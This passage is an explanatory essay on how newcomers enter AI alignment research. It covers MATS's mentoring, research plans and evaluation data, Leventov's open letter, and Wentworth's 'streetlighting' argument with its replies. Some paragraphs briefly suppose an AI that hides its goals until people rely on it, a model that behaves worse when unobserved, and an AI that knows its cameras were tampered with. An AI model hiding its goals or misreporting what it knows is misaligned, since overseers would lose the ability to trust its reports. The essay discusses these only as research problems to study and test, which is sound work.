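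While raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, said the programme usually took 100 fellows twice a year. Mentors evaluated 93 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. MATS planned the summer cohort as its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The first autumn cohort, which finished on 4 December after ten weeks, was part of a move to three programmes a year. MATS offered its fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, so donors bore most of the financial cost of entering the field.

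Fellows can start work without deciding whose account of the alignment problem is right. How much say they have in their project depends on the stream. In a summer stream on agent foundations, the mentor planned to describe the state of his research, hear what interested the fellows and settle on topics by the second week. The mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity chose the direction themselves and let fellows decide on tactics. In one of the autumn biosecurity streams that MATS advertised, fellows could propose almost anything in the area if the mentor thought it useful and feasible. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitched projects at the start, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. That week lets a newcomer learn about a project by doing it, which Nanda and Wentworth both recommend, but all the projects are experimental work on language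 models.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' research, though some assigned topics or offered a list. The median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them.

### The research plan

Partway through the programme, fellows have to argue that their project is worth doing. In 2023, MATS required a research plan one month into the in-person phase. Fellows had to describe the threat model they were targeting, give the project's theory of change, and list planned outputs and deadlines.

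Suppose a fellow is building a test of whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. The threat model might be an AI that hides its goals until people have come to rely on it. The fellow's theory of change would have to cover who would run the test and what they would do if a model failed. The schedule might allow three weeks for a first version and three months for a paper. If the fellow can write the schedule but can't name anyone who would use the test, they have found a gap in the project while they can still change it.

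Ten MATS alumni graded the plans in winter 2023–24, giving up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median marks were 15, 32 and 32, and the median total was 76 out of 100. Fellows scored about as well on justifying their projects as on planning them, but someone who accurately repeated a mentor's theory of change could have earned the same marks as someone who had worked out their own. Fellows also had help from research managers, MATS staff who checked in with most of them regularly and ran a workshop and office hours on the assignment.

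Fellows write the plan after they have found a mentor and spent several weeks on a project, so they have a reason to look for arguments in the project's favour. A plan written before they joined a stream would be a better test of independent judgement, but most newcomers would know too little to write a good one.

The plan also helps fellows find money. Many reused parts of it in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work, and 30 of the 42 who applied received funding. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Rocket and colleagues partly credit the plan, which they designed around the fund's application form. Even so, more fellows named funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end than at the beginning.

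### "Download but don't defer"

MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer" when they learn a mentor's model. Downloading the model means understanding it well enough to reason as the mentor would. In Nanda's terms, fellows should be able to use their mentor's inside view without making it their own all-things-considered view.

MATS gave this advice in reply to the criticism that newcomers in programmes that try to enlarge the field quickly may repeat their mentors' assumptions without examining them. MATS relies largely on fellows to challenge one another, since they see far more of their peers than of their mentors. Fellows generally shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to split up each stream in housing and discussion groups so that people with different agendas would mix. It also invited seminar speakers with opposing views. Several fellows switched mentors during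 the programme when their research interests diverged from their mentors'.

Some fellows also leave a mentor's agenda after learning it. Jesse Hoogland joined Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and now runs Timaeus, which studies that development. By winter 2023–24 he was a MATS mentor with an agenda for new fellows to learn.

Disagreeing with a mentor can be risky, however. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS selects them partly on the mentor's endorsement (MATS, 2026). Fellows have some protection because reviewers also assess their work without knowing whose it is. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that fellows can be reluctant to admit problems to someone who evaluates them, and offer research managers as other people they can talk to. Some mentors may not welcome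 questions about the agenda. One fellow complained of a mentor who wanted "just to code and not ask or think about the high level".

In winter 2023–24, MATS also held seven weekly discussions on questions that divide the field, such as how AGI will arise, how hard alignment is and how to prioritise research. The median fellow attended four, and 57% would have preferred fewer. One said it became much harder to spare about half a day for the reading and discussion as deadlines approached. MATS then decided to make the discussions opt-in for later cohorts. A fellow with ten weeks to produce something may be right to put the project first, but fellows who never question their agenda are probably the least likely to sign up.

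### Leventov's letter

In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, Roman Leventov (2023) argued that MATS (then called SERI MATS) was leaving too much to mentors. He thought independent researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, because they have to judge for themselves what counts as progress. PhD students may absorb this judgement from an adviser over several years, if the adviser has it, but MATS fellows have only months to do so.

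Leventov looked through the previous cohort's seminars and found only two that touched on method or strategy: a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing. He wanted many more, including some on ethics, and later suggested inviting the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark. He also thought that many newcomers were taking courses in machine learning engineering when cognitive science would have helped them more, and that they were concentrating on aligning language models, which he expected other designs to replace.

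One commenter called the letter "just wrong" in several ways. The commenter argued that engineers have to think concretely, that software experiments are so quick that it is harder to stay wrong for long, and that solving alignment for current systems would be excellent practice for later ones. The commenter also said Leventov should have defended his disputed assumptions about AI before using them to ask MATS to change its teaching. Leventov replied that he had been talking about people who planned to do theory, and that they could learn more from reading about other engineers' mistakes than from making their own.

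Another objection was that MATS prepares many people for jobs at existing organisations. Leventov accepted that researchers joining a team with a clear agenda need philosophy of science less. But he pointed out that MATS also trains independent researchers and founders, who have to set their own strategy.

Kidd answered that MATS was already teaching much of what Leventov wanted. It had run workshops on breaking problems down and choosing a research strategy, and staff gave fellows individual help with both. Its curriculum aimed to develop breadth, depth and originality, the last of which included identifying threat models and working backwards from them. Kidd was open to a seminar on ethics but thought most fellows would gain more from studying what their own projects required. Leventov said he was glad to hear it, and that none of this had been visible from outside.

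Another commenter suspected that MATS left such matters to its mentors and thought Leventov should write to them instead. Kidd confirmed that mentors had the final say on the projects they offered and how they taught, while fellows could choose whether to attend the general curriculum. So mentors are best placed to encourage independent thought, though fellows are supposed to examine the mentors' own assumptions.

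Leventov and Kidd also disagreed about how many agendas the field needs. Leventov thought that, with limited resources and perhaps little time before powerful AI, five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment would be enough. He expected a combination of existing approaches to cover almost everything people value, and he favoured those with momentum because people were more likely to apply them. Kidd saw some chance that the field would need a radically new approach, so he wanted MATS to support a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might prove useful in different futures. On Leventov's view, it does little harm for newcomers to gather around a handful of established agendas, but on Kidd's, some of them should be working on ideas that look unpromising today.

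Leventov added that AI laboratories were planning to have AI systems do much of the research. If so, he thought, programmes should worry less about how much research people produce and train more people to find flaws in research. Kidd thought the distinction between producing and evaluating research was less clear, because two AI systems that generate alignment strategies might also criticise each other's strategies. Fellows who learn to find flaws in a mentor's theory of change would be practising the skill Leventov described.

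### What fellows learned in ten weeks

The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows. Rocket and colleagues asked them to rate themselves from 1 to 10 on four qualities at the beginning and end of the programme, and asked mentors to rate them on the same qualities halfway through.

| Quality | What a 10 meant | Fellows' average gain | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | World-class skills for the chosen research | +1.53 | 7.4 |
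| Breadth | Able to discuss any major organisation's agenda as fluently as its own researchers expect | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | Could lead a research team | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | A strong grasp of what drives AI development, and a well-developed case for the chosen direction | +1.25 | 7.0 |

Fellows reported the most progress in understanding other people's agendas, even though each of them worked mainly on one. Sharing meals and housing with fellows from other streams may have taught them more than another reading list would have. They reported the least progress in theory of change, the quality closest to an inside view about what to work on. On that scale, a 5 meant having a rough model of the risks but a weaker understanding of which agendas would help most. A fellow who started at 5 and made average progress would have finished a little above 6.

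Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end, perhaps because they had discovered how much they did not know. The same discovery could hide real progress by others. But the fellows had just spent a winter on the programme, which gave them a reason to believe it had improved them. Mentors tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves, so the fellows do not seem to have overrated their ability. However, the mentors had picked these fellows from a large pool, and because they rated them only once, their ratings cannot show whether the fellows improved.

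Fellows would also have learned something without MATS. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with one, and 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment. MATS saved fellows time only to the extent that they learned more than they would have elsewhere, and that difference can't be measured without a comparison group.

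In a testimonial on the MATS home page, Thomas Larsen estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have without the program. He would otherwise have taught himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning for agents that cannot fully describe their environment. He would have chosen it because he liked mathematics, since he had no inside view on which parts of alignment were important.

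Larsen attended in summer 2022, when MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for 5 weeks online and 8 in person. Taken literally, his estimate means that those 13 weeks were worth at least 39 weeks of studying alone. He worked with Wentworth that summer and with Nate Soares of MIRI in a later cohort, and says he gained a much deeper view of the problem and could focus on the parts that mattered most. So he acquired an inside view while working under people who already had strong ones. He later left MIRI to found a policy advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. This deeper view may therefore have been more useful to him than any one technical agenda.

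He is the kind of newcomer the delay question is about, and his is the clearest account from any MATS fellow of time saved. But he doesn't explain where the factor of three comes from, and an organisation is unlikely to put a testimonial on its home page from a fellow who learned little.

### What research plans and mentors' evaluations can measure

In May 2026, MATS compiled 31 analyses of its own data to help decide how to choose fellows for the autumn (MATS, 2026). Several also bear on whether MATS can tell which fellows have learned to think well about the problem.

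MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares grades on research plans (SRP and FRP) with mentors' evaluations and later publications. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how much of the variation in mentors' evaluations is predictable from application data, such as education and coding test scores. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines whether the separate scores mentors give measure different things.

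| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor's evaluation | Plan grade and having published | Variance in evaluations explained by application data | Variance in evaluations due to one overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 8% | 60% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 34% | 66% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 26% | 69% |

Even the highest correlation between plan grades and mentors' evaluations is weak. The apparent decline may be due to chance, because each figure comes from fewer than 100 people. MATS describes the correlations with publications as modest but generally positive, though its figures are indistinguishable from zero.

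The weak correlations could mean that the grades are mostly noise, or that graders and mentors judge different things. A mentor mainly sees how well someone carries out research, while the graders also consider whether the research would reduce risk. Nanda thinks researchers can be good at carrying out research without knowing much about whether it would reduce risk. If so, the correlations should be weak. Having two people grade each plan independently would help distinguish these explanations, because grades that are mostly noise would not agree. MATS recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes fellows think through their reasons, while relying on mentors to judge how well fellows did.

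Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but a single factor accounts for most of the variation in all four scores. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Fellows who are good at research may also know more about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, the scores don't reliably show whether a fellow has come to understand the problem or only become a better programmer. The mentors' ratings from winter 2023–24 used slightly different scales but may well have the same weakness.

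MATS writes in its analysis that application data explain less than 25% of the variance in these evaluations, but the figures it reports are 8%, 34% and 26%. The data therefore explained up to about a third of the variance in these cohorts, and some of that is probably chance, because each calculation used several predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows. MATS thinks much of a fellow's performance depends on what happens after they arrive, including how well they suit their mentor and project. If that is right, a good match between newcomer and agenda matters a great deal, and nobody can predict it well from an application.

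### The wait to get in

For most applicants, the delay comes before they meet a mentor. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made roughly 120 offers. Mentors' time is one of the main constraints. In winter 2023–24, 95% of the mentors who answered a survey said taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

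People rejected by MATS may spend months improving their applications, and this delay has little to do with conflicting accounts of the problem. More introductory activity does not seem to help much. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, each summer 2026 applicant listed. When an applicant wanted by at least one stream was compared with a randomly chosen applicant wanted by none, the first had the higher count 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

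This selectivity also makes it hard to tell how much MATS influences its fellows' later careers. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But it looks for talented people who already want such careers, and many of them would have entered the field without it. As with BlueDot's figures, the useful comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

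In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey that counted how many attributed the program's effect on them to each of several causes. Increased research or technical skill had 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24, a reference from a mentor 21, and individual support from MATS staff 13. The commentary says that connections and a stronger résumé dominate and that alumni name skill less often. Connections and résumé do have 54 mentions combined, but alumni named skill more often than either one.

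The distinction matters for the delay question because skill helps a newcomer do useful work sooner, while a résumé and a reference may mostly help one qualified person get a job ahead of another. The survey was optional, and MATS warns that the alumni who answered were probably more engaged and successful than the rest. The benefits don't include choosing a better agenda, so the survey can't show whether MATS helped anyone do that.

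### Who chooses the agenda

Fellows and streams choose each other. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who had accepted offers for summer 2026. Of these, 40 (37%) joined the stream they had ranked first, and 66 (61%) joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one that was not on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. Some applicants also received interest from streams they had not marked when they first applied. MATS concludes that these early choices matter little and that it could make the questions about them optional.

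Late matching spares newcomers from having to pick an agenda before they know much about any of them. It also means that many fellows spend their first months of research on an agenda that was not among their favourites, because its mentors were the ones who accepted them. The experience may broaden their interests, but it also means that the number of fellows working on each agenda reflects mentors' decisions as well as fellows' own.

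The application may also favour people with conventional opinions. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked a set of AI risks, and MATS gave each ranking a "theory-of-change score" from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order. Of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, 15.1% were wanted by at least one stream, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. MATS wants to keep the score as an effective screen that takes little effort. It may well identify people who have read and understood the main arguments, but it would also favour someone who had copied the usual opinion over someone with a careful case for an unusual threat model. That is odd for a programme whose fellows are supposed not to defer. The score's effect was somewhat weaker among applicants for experimental work who reached the last stage, where mentors look at people more closely.

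MATS has even more influence through its choice of mentors. Rocket and colleagues report that its executives judge a prospective mentor's agenda by how much it might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it might lead to a new paradigm. The executives worried that with about 60 fellows in a field of some 500 technical researchers, they could steer the whole field by accident. After a winter when interpretability was especially prominent, they planned to reduce its share and support more work on evaluations, oversight and control.

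Akash, who by then worked in AI policy, raised the question of steering in the comments on the retrospective. Before a careers fair, 23 fellows had named the organisations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash doubted that most fellows could do the most good there, and thought MATS should recruit many more mentors in governance. Nanda, who worked at DeepMind, replied that the companies' alignment teams did useful work and were good places to learn, particularly for fellows in interpretability. Akash answered that MATS selects both the mentors and the fellows, so it has a lot of influence over the fellows' interests.

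Kidd said that MATS had tried to find governance mentors by approaching 25 researchers for the next two programmes and asking them to tell their colleagues. Seven more people expressed interest. He thought other fellowships were already using most of the available people. Discussing the careers survey, he said that fellows seemed to like the idea of working for a government institute or an evaluation organisation but preferred to continue with their current agenda. This hardly surprised him, because they had faced so much competition to join MATS and work on that agenda in particular.

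## The argument that newcomers settle where results come easily

John Wentworth thinks researchers' decisions to stay with a problem or leave it have gradually led most of the field to the wrong problems. He had hoped alignment would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster. By December 2024, when he published *The Field of AI Alignment*, he considered that hope "basically dead".

Wentworth begins with an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Critics call it streetlighting when researchers work on what is easy to study instead of what matters most. Wentworth thinks the large majority of AI safety researchers do this.

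He doesn't argue for that claim in the essay. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he refers readers to earlier posts by himself and Nate Soares. He also apologises for speculating about what goes on in other people's heads. He aims to explain how a field could end up streetlighting, and a reader can find the explanation plausible without agreeing that alignment has ended up that way.

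### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's example involves two research problems. One is eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. For example, an AI might guard a diamond and predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the picture will look fine, though the AI might know that the diamond is gone. Developers can train the AI to answer questions, but they can only mark its answers in cases they understand themselves. In those cases, an AI that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that says what people would believe from watching the cameras, so the training doesn't favour the truthful one.

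In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The method is meant for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so the honest side will usually win. A beginner can build a small version with existing models, for instance by showing the debaters a text the judge can't see, and measure how often the judge picks the right answer.

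Alice and Bob are new computer science graduates who enter the field through MATS, AI Safety Camp or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. In other versions of the story, she continues until she burns out or until her funders see that she has produced nothing and stop funding her. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives, but progress on those problems is very hard to measure, while Bob's results are easy to see.

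Carol starts on ELK too. She notices that tampering with the sensors could make a failure undetectable, and briefly wonders whether someone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to start, so within seconds she reflexively turns back to easier problems and finds a reason afterwards. She might say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version will still help a little, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

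Selection changes the field when Alice leaves her problem and Bob stays with his, even if neither does anything foolish. Carol stays in the field but switches to an easier problem. These two mechanisms need different remedies. Funders might keep Alice by supporting her for longer, but Carol would spend the extra time on the easier problem. Wentworth doesn't expect argument to help Carol either, because someone who loses one excuse will soon find another.

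### How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

Selection could strongly favor easy problems even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter more. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each time they need a new grant or a new reason to continue, 50% of those on the hard problem stay, compared with 90% of those on the easy one. After three rounds, about 6 people remain on the hard problem (50 × 0.5³) and 36 on the easy one (50 × 0.9³), so the easy problem has about 85% of the remaining researchers.

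| Assumption | People on the hard problem | People on the easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 36 | 85% |
| 70% continue on the hard problem in each round | 17 | 36 | 68% |
| 90% continue on both | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 85 of the 100 newcomers start on the hard problem | 11 | 11 | 51% |
| 50 more join each problem every round, for many rounds | 100 | 500 | 83% |

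A steady supply of newcomers keeps some people working on the hard problem but hardly improves the balance between it and easier problems. Helping people stay on the hard problem works better than persuading more of them to start there, since 85 out of 100 newcomers would have to do so to produce an even split.

However, the numbers would be the same if the 44 people who left the hard problem were right to leave. If nobody can make progress on it yet, they are more useful elsewhere, and the six who remain may be the most stubborn rather than the most able. Wentworth accepts that, under his selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A headcount therefore can't show whether people left because of bad incentives or good judgement. Two commenters on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* disagreed about the shares of work in different areas, with a third in evaluations and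 demonstrations and a fifth in mechanistic interpretability. One guessed that better incentives would cut these shares by at least half, and the other thought they were reasonable.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the incentives while keeping the problems the same. Funders could give some people who start on a hard problem three years of support with no demand for results, and give comparable people the usual short grants. If many more of the first group stayed with their problem, incentives would be driving people away. What those who stayed achieved would help show whether the others had been right to leave.

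The evidence so far is mostly personal testimony. One reader of the essay said almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should, and that they would have stopped sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. Another described spending months at a time on the hard version of the problem, isolated and unfunded, and burning out every time. Both accounts fit Wentworth's description of selection, but people who recognise themselves in an essay are more likely to reply to it.

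There is less evidence for avoidance, which happens too quickly for most people to notice. One reader doubted that it happens, because researchers gain respect for pointing out new difficulties like sensor tampering. Someone replied that, five years earlier, people had openly said the real problems were too difficult and they would work on something they could get funded. But they were choosing deliberately, whereas Carol avoids the problem by reflex. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants had to solve puzzle-game levels in one attempt, and apparently kept inventing assumptions that made the puzzle simpler. A reader who teaches people how to think, and sometimes deliberately tries to get them stuck, said they tend to go quiet and that this seems to be when the real work happens. So some people keep thinking when they are stuck.

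Avoidance would also make a headcount misleading. Suppose 10 of the 50 people who start on the hard problem drift to an easier version of it and then continue at the easy problem's rate of 90% per round. After three rounds, 5 people are still working on the hard part and 7 are working on the easier version. A survey of research topics would list all 12 under the hard problem, against 36 under the easy one. The field would look more balanced than it would without avoidance, although fewer people would be working on the hard part.

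### When it makes sense to search under the light

Thomas Kwa replied that much of this "streetlighting" is an efficient way to choose problems by tractability, and that it does harm only when researchers can't also take relevance into account. He recognised two of Carol's excuses as standard problem-solving techniques: adding assumptions to understand a problem, and solving an easier version first. Engineers use both successfully, as long as somebody eventually returns to the hard version.

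Even *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a general argument for the opposite approach, makes a similar exception. It says that work on the manageable parts of a project is wasted if the hard part can't be solved, but that an easy part can come first if it helps with the hard part or shows whether anyone can solve it. By this standard, Carol's simpler problem is a good choice if it will teach her something about ELK. Wentworth complains that she never checks whether it will.

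Kwa also doubted that researchers know which parts of alignment are hard. Theorists' lists of core problems differ, and Paul Christiano has published 27 points on which he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. If most of these people are mistaken, those who refuse to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. Kwa guessed that this had historically done as much damage as streetlighting. He thought decision theory had once taken up about 30% of researchers' time, though he was unsure of the figure. He suspected that MIRI had chosen it partly because it was the problem MIRI could best hire for, which would mean that theorists had been streetlighting too.

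Other readers questioned Wentworth's verdicts on Alice and Bob. One thought he was far too confident that ELK and debate would fail, since the known objections to them are worst-case arguments and don't prove that no patched-together solution could work. If so, Alice may have given up at the first serious obstacle, and Bob was right to continue.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed that most alignment work on current kinds of AI was streetlighting but thought it wrong to dismiss the field for that reason. He argued that most work in any field is poor, and a few people do good work anyway. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing towards AGI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that in alignment, the poor work is also what spreads best. Gao said this had long been true of AI as well. Many academics disliked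 GPT-2, and when an important paper on how language models improve with scale first appeared, hardly anyone noticed it.

During this exchange, Wentworth partly exempted interpretability from his criticism. He thought 90% of the work was poor, but that the pressures on the field were not too bad, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected. He was much harsher about four other lines of research that Gao suggested, including work on debate, and called them basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people. So a newcomer who chooses interpretability because it is easy to enter has not necessarily made the mistake Wentworth describes.

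Visible results can also guard researchers against self-deception. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the former Refine participant, helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth cited as an example of people making progress on the hard problems. He thought theory was neglected and might be crucial, but he also thought that blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly and that research on debate was vitally important. He quoted a colleague who said that turning an idea into an experiment or model is one of the main ways to check it against reality, and that people can easily fool themselves with beautiful philosophy. Bob's small results give him some protection against fooling himself, but only on the questions his experiments can answer.

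Readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed the essay about a year later, as part of an annual vote on older posts. One reviewer found much of it insightful but objected to treating alignment as a single big problem that everyone must face directly. The reviewer argued that people can do great work by following their curiosity and research taste, if those are well enough developed. That condition excludes many newcomers, who have had little time to develop research taste. Kwa also reviewed the essay and scored it −4. He accepted that AI laboratories have an incentive to believe alignment is easy, but he read most of the essay as someone who prefers physics-like approaches complaining that other researchers have different tastes. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists his review among the particularly interesting ones.

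### Whether physicists would do better

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He believes that most people who entered alignment in recent years came through university effective altruism clubs, and that the typical science or engineering undergraduate in those clubs lacks the skill to get started on the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see a place to start right away. If he is right, this would address both mechanisms, because people who are making progress have less reason to leave or to avoid the hard problems.

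He later explained that he cares less about physicists' raw intelligence than about the range of applied mathematics they know. Physicists notice when part of the problem resembles something familiar, and they borrow the tools that worked there. He thought people could learn most of this by themselves if they stayed motivated, and he based his study guide on that idea.

Kidd replied that this was a poor description of MATS. Only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, BlueDot's course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Wentworth was describing how people first enter the field, and some of these professionals may have started in a student club, but they had more training by the time they reached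 MATS than his account suggests. Before Wentworth's essay, MATS had also said that about 10% of its fellows were postdocs and that it wanted more of them.

Kwa objected to this remedy because technical training doesn't seem to prevent streetlighting. Dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already work on alignment, and Wentworth presumably thinks most of them are streetlighting too. Kwa suggested changing the incentives instead, by making the core problems easier to study, running workshops for progress that ordinary conferences can't recognise, and paying researchers more when their results are hard for outsiders to judge. Another reader suggested that people in Alice's position publish an account of what failed, since newcomers who hear only about successes will keep choosing the problems that produce them.

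One researcher doubted that the missing ability was the kind a physics postdoc has, and thought a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more. Einstein, for example, took about a decade to get from his first inkling of relativity to a theory. Someone replied that funders would struggle to decide whom to support if good work can go so long without visible results. Another commenter asked whether Wentworth had checked what happens when physics postdocs are given the core problems, and whether anything had come out of ILIAD. In his essay, Wentworth relies on his impressions of the people he has met.

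### Advice for people who stay with the hard problems

A newcomer persuaded by Wentworth still has to find out what the hard problems are. In November 2025, tsvibt wrote in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that no list of them exists and that reading everything ever written on alignment wouldn't give a newcomer one. He had worked on these problems for about a decade and mentored others. He recommended little beyond some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing.

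He warns that the most important problems tend to be illegible, so people who work on them will probably get less funding and mentorship and find fewer jobs and collaborators. He suggests doing some legible work alongside them and keeping a way out. He would rather a newcomer admit that the drawbacks are too great than take a neighbouring job and pretend that it addresses the hard parts. If people followed this advice, Alice would still leave, but Carol would at least be aware of the choice she had made.

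For practice, tsvibt recommends inventing complete proposals for safe AGI and finding the fundamental reason each one fails, perhaps five in a row before doing anything else. Beginners who work only on components may not notice when a proposal just moves the difficulty to a part nobody is examining. The exercise resembles what Refine's participants did for ten weeks. He also wants newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions, and to start doubting those borrowed answers one by one. He acknowledges that he wrote the advice in a day and without supporting evidence.

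His standards are stricter than Wentworth's. He warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will also be stumbling around under the streetlight. In the comments he compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likens most current research to making better sketches of the moon, and most agent foundations work to mathematicians playing around, which he considers healthy and eventually useful but very slow. Wentworth, by contrast, thinks the theorists at ILIAD are making progress. These two leading critics of streetlighting disagree about which research counts as streetlighting, which supports Kwa's point that nobody has established which problems are the hard ones.

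The disagreement can leave even a promising recruit unsure where to go. A physics PhD student replied to Wentworth's essay that they wanted to help but had no ideas for AI research. The only route they knew was MATS, which sounded likely to lead to streetlighting. One person told them to avoid the field's influence and think about minds from scratch. Another recommended MATS as a place to hear the arguments for many agendas, even if the project itself proved useless. Tsvi objected that the programme would use up their motivation and expose them to pressure to do streetlight research. Another participant disagreed about the value of MATS, but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early and wanted some of them to have a year or two of secure funding.

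The argument has since widened to whether alignment should be a science or a branch of engineering. *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment* expresses regret that most alignment research no longer aims at the deep scientific progress its founders wanted. In the discussion, one sceptic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and someone replied that motion and life had also looked hopelessly messy before Newton and Darwin. A contributor to early work in agent foundations called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems people are now building. Another commenter pointed out that steam engines came a century before thermodynamics, and was told that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat.

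### Whether the effect needs conflicting descriptions

Wentworth's selection mechanism requires only that two problems differ in difficulty and that the value of research is harder to measure than its output. Researchers who agreed completely about what alignment is could still divide it into parts, get results on the easy ones and drift towards them. Carol starts on ELK and avoids its difficult part without ever encountering a rival account of the problem.

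However, conflicting descriptions probably make the effect stronger. When funders can't agree on what would count as solving the problem, they have more reason to judge people by visible results. Disagreement also gives Carol respectable excuses for working on something easier, because each excuse is a view that some experienced researcher sincerely holds. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* makes the related point that research that is too concrete on one person's model of AI risk can be too abstract on another's. A newcomer accused of streetlighting can therefore usually find an expert who disagrees with the accusation.

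Organisations can choose among the accounts too. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's view, if read loosely, leaves room for racing, so the company adopts it, and an even more convenient version spreads among the staff. This kind of selection does need conflicting accounts, and it affects newcomers because the company then hires for the agenda that fits the account it chose.

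Even if everyone agreed that ELK was the central problem, Alice would not necessarily return to it. She would still have nothing to show after a few months, and Bob would still have his results. But funders would know that Bob was working on something else, and they could see how few people were still working on ELK.

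## Mechanistic interpretability: an agenda with a clear way in

After a month on mechanistic interpretability, a beginner can expect to have built several small things that work, whereas a month on ELK will probably produce no concrete results. If conflicting accounts of alignment lead newcomers to choose the clearest agenda, many of them should end up in mechanistic interpretability.

The agenda is also easy to describe. Researchers can read every number a neural network uses, including the intermediate results (called activations), and they want to know what the numbers mean.

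### From the basics to a project

Nanda's advice to beginners, last revised in September 2025, is to learn the bare minimum and then start doing research. He allows at most a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours. Wentworth's study guide would take roughly ten times as long.

During that month, the beginner writes a small transformer from scratch and learns a few standard techniques well enough to program them. In one exercise, an AI model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The beginner feeds them to GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model, and records the activations about halfway through the network. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives a "steering vector", a list of numbers that should represent happiness. The beginner adds it to the activations while GPT-2 writes, and has another model rate how happy the results seem. The exercise has worked if the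 ratings go up, which the beginner can check without having a view on AI takeover.

The beginner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda suggests switching approaches after two hours without learning anything. Later projects run in sprints of one or two weeks, and after each sprint the beginner should drop the project unless it looks truly promising. A full-time beginner could therefore reach this last stage within two months.

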